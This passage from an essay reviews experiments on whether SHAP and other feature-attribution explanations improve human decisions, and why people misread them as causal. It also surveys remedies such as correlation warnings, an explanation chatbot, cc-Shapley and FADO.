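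Explanations also helped doctors in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, in which 76 dermatologists made diagnoses with a model's predictions alone and with both predictions and explanations. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas recognised and the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared) rose from 79.9 per cent without explanations to 82.7 per cent with them (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because each doctor worked under both conditions, differences in skill between doctors cannot account for the gain, but practice could have contributed if the explanations always came second.

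*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment with dermatologists, from 2024, and found that explanations did not improve on the AI's advice alone. Combining independent judgements from doctors and the AI did raise accuracy, by 3 percentage points. This is about as much as explanations achieved in the other study, and it doesn't require doctors to interpret an attribution.

With text, the benefit of explanations seems to depend on what people already know. Most readers can recognise an angry review without highlighted words, but few know which words give away a fake one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. All three types of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy at detecting deception. They made little difference for positive and negative texts,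 because even someone who made the best possible use of both people's own answers and the explanations would have done hardly better than with the answers alone.

The counsellors and the investors worked with tables of facts about a person. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes conflicting results across types of explanation. It also describes the evidence on whether feature-based explanations improve accuracy as insufficient, particularly for tabular data like theirs.

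### Feeling informed

People can also feel that an explanation has helped when it has taught them little. Psychologists have found that people think they understand how a bicycle works until asked to explain it, a tendency known as the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether SHAP values produce the same illusion.

In the larger of their two studies, 107 online participants played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default, and rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the model. They rated their understanding again after each of four further steps: exploring a version of the table that shaded each fact red or blue according to its SHAP value, writing an account of how the model worked, answering eight questions about its predictions for new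 borrowers, and seeing their results. Another 40 people went through the same steps with a moderator, but saw the SHAP values from the start.

| Average rating of own understanding | Online (107 people) | With a moderator (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring SHAP values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an account of the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering the questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
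| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups did better than chance but had learned less than they thought. Writing an account of the model lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, whose members spent longer on it. The online participants stayed confident until they saw their results.

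Online participants were already overconfident before they saw any SHAP values. They rated their understanding at 4.33, well above their final rating. The explanations raised the initial rating by 0.42, and the test results then lowered it by 0.99. Everyone had SHAP values before the test, so the study cannot show whether people would have scored lower without them. All the test questions were about the model, not about why borrowers default.

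*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also found, in a study of 3,735 interactions between people and AI, that Shapley explanations could make people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions more accurate. The automatic scores that researchers use to rate explanations were poor predictors of how clear people found the explanations.

Findings on doctors' attitudes are less consistent. In the review of medical imaging, 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence. But *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found no significant change in trust, satisfaction or understanding when clinicians received explanations as well as a model's output. Neither result is much evidence about accuracy, because a doctor can trust a model more without using it any better.

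### What could reconcile the results

The most important factor may be whether people can check an explanation against the case. When a heatmap marks one corner of a product, an inspector can look there, see a scratch and judge it for herself without knowing how the model works. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that people's reliance on AI depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently than on whether they receive an explanation.

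An entry on the counsellor's panel is much harder to check. She can confirm that the man went to college, but nothing in his file can confirm whether a degree goes with higher or lower risk among people like him, because that is a pattern across thousands of past cases. This difference would explain why explanations help more clearly with images than with tables, but researchers would have to test this by varying how easily people can check the same explanation.

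Whether an explanation helps also depends on the model's accuracy, because an explanation can help people simply by persuading them to accept more of the model's answers. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 per cent of the time. People cannot tell which of its answers are right, so they accept 70 per cent of them indiscriminately and choose the opposite answer in the remaining cases. They will be right 62 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If a persuasive chart raises acceptance to 80 per cent, their accuracy rises to 68 per cent, though they have learned nothing about any case. If the model were right only 40 per cent of the time, the same chart would lower their accuracy from 46 to 44 per cent.

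Some benefits reported in the literature could therefore arise because explanations persuade people to follow accurate models. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites several studies in which explanations made people follow advice more often without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. A placebo group would help test this, because if persuasion alone produces the benefit, a meaningless chart that persuades people equally well should raise their accuracy by the same amount.

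Explanations can also help and harm judgement at the same time. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had influenced its recommendations. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold it responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more of them.

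If an explanation helps people catch six bad recommendations and extra trust makes them accept six others, the average effect is zero. But Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations. People reported their own trust and responsibility, so those already inclined to trust the AI may have differed in other ways that affected their answers.

Explanations sometimes help people notice that a prediction is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* describes cases in which people without medical training misjudged a radiology report on their own, and the AI misjudged it too. When they saw the explanation for the AI's wrong answer, they changed to the right one. The explanation seems to have prompted them to reconsider the report, whose text was available to them.

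People tend to welcome explanations that fit their prior beliefs and resist those that don't. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), many cardiovascular clinicians said that SHAP charts agreed with their experience. One said of the blood test at the top of a chart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Such agreement can make a doctor more confident in a wrong prediction as easily as in a right one. Chromik and colleagues saw people resist explanations that showed effects they had not expected, and some called the AI's behaviour "illogical".

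The same display can therefore lead people to accept more of a model's predictions in one experiment and fewer in another, depending on how often it conflicts with their beliefs. Participants in Matschak and colleagues' study tended to lose accuracy by accepting bad recommendations, while the investors and counsellors seem to have lost it by overriding good ones. An experiment that includes both kinds of case may find no overall effect.

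Most experiments also end before people can learn from their mistakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that the typical study was a single session with about 30 tasks and no feedback on whether decisions had been right. Only ten included any condition with feedback. With feedback, people might discover that a particular entry on the panel was misleading them, or learn to use the panel well, but few experiments could detect either. The counsellors received no feedback either, so in this respect the experiments resemble real work.

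### Predicting an outcome and changing it

In nearly all these studies, people judged what was true or predicted what would happen. Counsellors, doctors and managers also have to decide what to do about it, and reading an explanation as causal can ruin that decision without affecting the forecast.

Suppose an employment service has 200 job seekers, half of whom receive a subsidy. The subsidy doesn't affect whether they find work, but a long gap since their last job does. Of the people with a long gap, 80 per cent become long-term unemployed, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Long gaps are much more common among people who receive the subsidy.

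| | With subsidy | Without subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Long gap since last job | 80 people | 20 people |
| No long gap | 20 people | 80 people |
| Become long-term unemployed | 68 people | 32 people |

A model that has data on the subsidy but not the gaps will rate everyone with the subsidy as high risk, and the panel will list the subsidy as the reason. One counsellor concludes that the subsidy discourages people from looking for work, while another takes it as a sign of some other difficulty. Both predict long-term unemployment for everyone who receives the subsidy and for nobody else, so both are right about 136 of the 200 people, and a study of their accuracy would find no difference between them.

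Then the service asks each counsellor how to help the 100 people with the subsidy. The first recommends withdrawing it, expecting the number who become long-term unemployed to fall from 68 to 32, as in the other group. The number stays at 68, and people have lost income with no benefit. The second checks their records, sees that 80 of them have long gaps, and arranges work placements for those 80. If a placement halves their risk, 32 of them become long-term unemployed, along with 4 of the other 20, so the total falls from 68 to 36.

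Forecasts can also get worse without any false causal belief, for example if investors count a borrower's competitiveness twice. Unlike the investors, the employment service needs to know what causes the outcome when it chooses training or other help for someone. But the trial scored the counsellors' ratings, which are forecasts.

None of the studies of benefit or harm described here report measuring causal beliefs. Dinu and colleagues recorded which model people chose, and Chromik and colleagues recorded how well people understood a model and how well they thought they understood it. The dermatologists made diagnoses. Matschak and colleagues asked who was responsible for a decision, which is a different question from what causes a price. Haag's meta-analysis used only classification accuracy. Tešić and Hahn did measure causal beliefs, in their salary experiments, but had no real outcomes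 to score people's advice against.

We therefore cannot attribute a fall in accuracy in any of these studies to causal overattribution, because distraction, double counting, misplaced trust or reasonable doubts about the model could each produce it. Stable accuracy does not show that people read explanations correctly either. Haag's small positive average could be accurate even if every participant mistook every chart for a list of causes, because none of them had to choose an intervention.

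## What corrects the causal reading

The simplest remedy is to tell readers what an explanation does not mean. Tešić and Hahn tried this in their second salary experiment. They divided its 271 participants into control, prediction and explanation groups, as before, and showed about half of each group a note about correlation.

### A warning about correlation

Tešić and Hahn took the idea from research on correcting misinformation and on health warnings for tobacco. The note for people who saw explanations said that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor can be correlated with a higher salary without causing it. It added that the explanations were about these correlations and "not about which factors are actually causing higher salary". The prediction group's note left out this last point, and the control group's note did not mention AI. The note appeared on its own page at the start,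 and participants saw a reminder before they answered the questions.

The note made people who had seen explanations less willing to recommend the steps (p = 0.01), and their ratings no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The note had no detectable effect on recommendations in the other groups, or on anyone's expectations about which factors go with a higher salary. This is how a good correction should work, because it should change beliefs about causes without changing beliefs about prediction.

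But the correction may have been incomplete. In this experiment, the prediction alone had already made people more willing to recommend the steps than the control group was. The note lowered willingness among readers of explanations to that raised level, but not detectably below it. With about 45 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest remaining difference.

Participants might have lowered their ratings partly out of obedience. They had just read that the factors might not be causes when they rated advice that made sense only if the factors were causes. A better test would repeat the questions some days later, without the reminder. Participants also spent under nine minutes on the study, whereas a counsellor would see the same note at every registration for months and might stop reading it.

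The note also applies equally to every factor. Ratings appear to have fallen for almost all nine factors, although a master's degree is much more likely to raise Tom's salary than an office plant is. Someone who follows the note becomes more cautious about real causes as well as false ones. The experiment did not have the factors' true effects to compare with the ratings, so it cannot show whether people's advice became more accurate.

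A warning like this addresses what readers think an explanation means, but it may not change what they pay attention to. Viewers of videotaped confessions still showed the camera bias after a warning. A counsellor could accept everything in the note and still think mainly about the man's degree because it is on her screen.

### Catching questions an explanation cannot answer

The note tells people what not to conclude, but it doesn't help them find the answer they wanted. Giving the answer without a warning doesn't work well either. In their interviews about credit scores, Xuan and colleagues gave participants a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation but never said why the earlier explanation could not answer it. Misreadings often persisted. One participant had assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones, and still thought so after reading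 the SHAP values.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built the Explanation Navigator, which combines a warning with an answer. They drew on research showing that people give up a misconception more readily when a text identifies it, explains why it is wrong and offers a correct alternative. The user looks at one explanation and types questions about it. The system handles each question in four steps:

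1. A language model works out what the user wants to know.
2. It compares this with a prepared description of the explanation on the screen, which covers its purpose, how the software produces it and what it cannot show.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the reply says so and gives the reason.
4. The system then shows another explanation that can answer it.

Separate software calculates the explanations from the credit model, so the language model does not have to make up any numbers. If someone looking at Alex's SHAP values asks whether more loan applications would lower his score, the reply should explain that a SHAP value describes how much his current number of applications contributes to the prediction, not the effect of more applications. It should then show a curve of how his predicted score changes with that number.

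Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP values or such curves. One group received only the explanation and a short description of it. Another used a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the last group used the full version. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of these questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often people gave it.

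| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot stated the limits | Chatbot stated the limits and showed an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Accuracy also rose on questions that the SHAP values could settle, from 67.6 per cent without a chatbot to 80.4 per cent with the full tool, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because chatbot users spent an extra six or seven minutes asking questions. Every chatbot in the online study mentioned some limits, so the effect of the warnings cannot be separated from the effect of having a chatbot. The comparison between the two chatbots is more convincing, since people used them for similar lengths of time. It suggests that a warning works better when it comes with an alternative answer, which the note in the salary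 experiment did not offer.

The study shows that people can learn the limits of an explanation, but it did not test whether they stop reading it causally. All the questions were about the model's score, not what makes people repay their debts. Developers could add to the prepared descriptions that the explanation does not show causes. However, the tool responds only when someone asks a question, and a counsellor who takes "over 56" for a cause may see nothing to ask about. Even if she did ask, the fourth step could not help her, because no explanation of the model alone can show what causes long-term unemployment.

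### Using causal knowledge to change the attributions

Martin and Haufe change the number instead of trying to change how people read it. Their method, cc-Shapley, is short for "causal context Shapley". Martin and Haufe keep the weights in the Shapley formula but suppose that someone has set the already known features, S, by intervention. Each term becomes

E[Y | Xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the outcome, E is its expected value, and do(S) means that someone set the features in S and did not merely observe them.

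In the breakfast example, a large breakfast counted against diabetes only because it helped to explain a high glucose reading. If someone had set the reading by hand, the reading would not be evidence about its usual causes. Learning about the breakfast would not change the probability of diabetes, so the breakfast gets a value of zero.

Martin and Haufe's equation can be used to calculate both kinds of value for the patient described earlier, who had a reading of 130, a breakfast of 85 units of carbohydrate and a 0.5 per cent probability of diabetes. The average probability is 15 per cent, and the reading alone would raise this patient's to 17.7 per cent, so the reading adds 2.7 percentage points if it is considered first. It subtracts 14.5 points if it is considered after the breakfast, and the average of the two is −5.9.

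| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose reading | −5.9 points | −5.9 points |
| Breakfast | −8.6 points | 0 |
| Total | −14.5 points | −5.9 points |

Unlike ordinary Shapley values, cc-Shapley values do not add up to the full difference between the prediction and the average, so a panel that used them could no longer present the prediction as a sum of its parts.

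Martin and Haufe prove that a feature's cc-Shapley value is always zero if no open path in the causal diagram links the feature to the outcome. This removes false credit that arises from observing a collider, so people who read cc-Shapley values causally would make fewer mistakes. They would still make some, because the remaining values are still not causal effects. The glucose reading, for example, keeps its value even though altering the reading would not cure diabetes. In the kidney disease simulation, insulin would also keep some credit, because patients who take it are more likely to have the disease.

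The method requires a correct causal diagram and assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It also needs two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, which is impossible for the employment service's ninety-five features without approximation. Martin and Haufe tested a simple version on 3,000 simulated linear systems. When a second feature was mainly a collider, taking it into account in the ordinary way usually changed the first feature's coefficient greatly, while their version barely changed it. In real data on proteins in cells, they found that one protein had a slight positive association with the outcome, which ordinary Shapley values obscured or reversed and cc-Shapley preserved. The true attribution is unknown in that case, so the result is plausible but unconfirmed.

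### Estimating what an intervention would do

A counsellor who wants to help someone needs to know what effect a change would have. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for every feature in a dataset. It compares the average outcome if everyone's value were one standard deviation above the mean with the average outcome if it were one standard deviation below, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the outcome. If job seekers' ages had a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 12, it would compare the average outcome if everyone were 57 with the average outcome if everyone were 33.

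FADO is a neural network trained on simulated datasets from eleven families of causal systems. The simulations' equations give the true effect of each feature, and the network learns to predict these effects from the data alone. It can then estimate feature effects in a real dataset without a causal diagram.

Training cannot recover information that a table does not contain. Suppose a feature and an outcome are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.5, normally distributed noise and no common cause. The feature's effect on FADO's scale is 1, or twice the correlation, if it causes the outcome, and 0 if the outcome causes it. The data look the same in both cases. If the two structures were equally common in training, the network's best estimate would be 0.5, which is wrong either way. Flaxman and colleagues show that with more data the ideal estimate approaches the truth if the data and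 the training assumptions together determine the effects, and otherwise approaches an average over the possible structures.

They tested FADO on 500 new simulated systems in each of eight settings. Its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.79 to 0.98, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. FADO did worst in the linear setting with normally distributed noise and next worst with hidden common causes, as the theory predicts. On data from 124 real randomised trials, its estimates of treatment effects correlated with the trials' own results at 0.85, compared with 0.96 for a method designed for that task. Random assignment had already removed confounding of the treatment in those trials, so estimating effects from real records of job seekers would be harder.

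A test with marketing data revealed a more serious weakness in FADO, which can mistake a consequence of the outcome for a cause. A retailer had randomly chosen which customers would receive an email and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that copied the outcome with some noise. This column resembles the locked account in fraud data. Changing it could not make anyone visit the website, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03. FADO also estimated the effect of the email at about zero, which was too low. In a simpler simulation, it correctly estimated almost no effect for a consequence of the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues consider FADO's rankings reliable but not its estimates of effect size.

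It may be more practical to estimate one important effect well. Carriero and colleagues note that researchers can build prediction models to answer a "what if" question about a particular intervention, but the assumptions this requires usually hold for at most one variable in a model. An employment service could run a trial of work placements and show their estimated benefit beside the risk score. This would help a counsellor decide what to do without having to infer it from a list of features.

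### Would a causal number still get too much weight?

Martin and Haufe, and Flaxman and colleagues, tested their methods on data but not on readers. If an explanation showed true causal effects, people would be right to read it causally, but they could still give the displayed causes too much weight. A panel showing the true effects of six features would still omit the other eighty-nine, and the word "causal" might even make readers less cautious about the six.

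People might also combine the numbers wrongly. In the study of wine predictions, everyone who saw signed attributions roughly added them up. Adding makes sense for SHAP values, but not for the effects of interventions. Suppose smoking raises the risk of kidney disease by 6 points, entirely by making high blood pressure more likely, and high blood pressure raises it by 15 points. Someone who adds the two effects will think a smoker with high blood pressure has 21 points of extra risk, when the correct figure is 15.

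An experiment could separate the effect of displaying information from the effect of the information itself. Participants would read the true effects of all the causes in a case, then see a panel repeating a few of them, which they would know had been chosen at random. They would then divide a budget among measures that act on the different causes. If they spent more on the causes in the panel, the panel would be influencing them even though its numbers were correct and added nothing new.

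### Reporting, training and feedback

Researchers who publish attributions could prevent some misreadings by describing more exactly what they calculated. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items. Researchers would state:

- the model and the output they are explaining
- what counts as a feature, and how they processed the values for display
- the baseline
- how the software treats missing features
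- how it samples sets of features or otherwise computes the result
- which mathematical properties the method has
- the size of any approximation error
- whether the attributions change when someone scrambles the model or its training labels
- how faithful or stable the attributions are
- which known problems might apply

Only the last item could catch a causal reading. Sarpong and Commey include causal misinterpretation in their table of known problems, but neither of their two completed example checklists mentions it. The only warning in the credit-risk example is that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. A researcher could therefore complete all ten items and still write that a feature "drives" repayment. An additional item could require authors to say whether each conclusion is about the model or the world, and to state the causal assumptions behind any conclusion about the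 world. Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist but have not tested whether it changes what researchers write or what readers believe.

Wan and colleagues (2023) want to change how people and algorithms communicate. They argue that people need to understand why an algorithm relates a feature to the outcome, and they call for reciprocity, room for negotiation and a shared objective reality to which both sides can refer. The trial did not test any of these changes, but in the employment service, a counsellor might see which past cases led the model to associate a degree with higher risk. She might also enter what she learned in the interview, see how the rating changed and challenge it if she still disagreed. Later outcomes would provide the shared reality.

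Before the trial, all the counsellors attended a face-to-face session about the system and could ask the researchers questions. Assessments in the SHAP centres were still less accurate when the panel listed college education. A general introduction therefore does not seem to be enough to correct the causal reading, although training on the difference between prediction and causation might do better.

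Feedback on outcomes would be slow, because it takes a year to find out whether someone has become long-term unemployed. It would also be hard for one counsellor to interpret. Suppose that, over 50 overrides of each kind, she is right 50 per cent of the time when the panel lists a degree and 60 per cent when it doesn't. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that large. The service could learn more by combining the results of many counsellors.

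Even accurate feedback might not correct a mistaken causal belief. In the earlier example of 200 job seekers, the counsellor who blamed the subsidy predicted outcomes as well as the one who didn't, so she would probably take her score as support for her belief. To correct it, she would need to see the results of an intervention, such as what happened to people the service randomly chose for work placements.

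### Withholding explanations

Organisations could also show people the prediction without an explanation. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025), published in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, argues for this in medicine on the grounds that causal interpretations are difficult to avoid and can mislead doctors. An explanation that matches a doctor's beliefs can strengthen them through confirmation bias, while one that conflicts with medical knowledge can lead the doctor to reject a good model. The paper recommends basing trust on validation, which checks a model's predictions, and on impact studies, which measure whether using the model improves the decisions doctors and patients make together.

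Withholding explanations has more evidence about its effect on decisions than the other remedies, because every comparison between explained predictions and predictions alone tests it. It would have helped the investors and probably the counsellors who saw college education on the panel. Haag's meta-analysis suggests that it would reduce accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, but the loss would be larger for some tasks. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, cite a result in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 points more accurately with heatmaps than with predictions alone. Withholding explanations also may not stop all causal readings, since the prediction alone made people more willing to recommend action in the second salary experiment.

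Hatherley and colleagues wrote mainly to answer critics who object that explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but their case also applies here. They argue that doctors who cannot see the reasons for an output may not be justified in accepting it, cannot tell whether bias has affected it, and have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. A counsellor who doubts an unexplained "high risk" rating faces the same difficulty. If she learns that the rating depends on a subsidy the man no longer receives, she has a specific reason to override it, and he has a reason to contest it. Developers need explanations too, because a correct diagnosis would not have revealed that the tumour classifier was relying on the patient's eyeball.

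These are good reasons for someone to see an explanation, but they don't require every counsellor to see six features in every case. Hatherley and colleagues accept that information about a system's reliability can also help doctors justify their decisions, and that explanations may fail to reveal spurious correlations. An employment service could give explanations to its auditors and to job seekers who want to contest a rating, and show counsellors only the rating in routine cases. It might not be allowed to refuse explanations to the people affected. Flaxman and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act includes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of individual decisions in high-risk settings.

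Another option is to delay the explanation. Hatherley and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing" to reduce over-reliance and overconfidence. Users might have to wait thirty seconds, or make their own judgement, before they see the system's output. If a counsellor wrote down what she thought was keeping the man out of work before she saw the panel, it could not determine which causes came to mind first. She would also have a note of his years in a shrinking industry to compare with the six features. This acts on attention, which a warning about correlation may leave unchanged, but its effect on how much causal weight people give the features is unknown. It could also backfire, because a counsellor who has written down her view of the man's degree may defend it more firmly when the panel conflicts with it.
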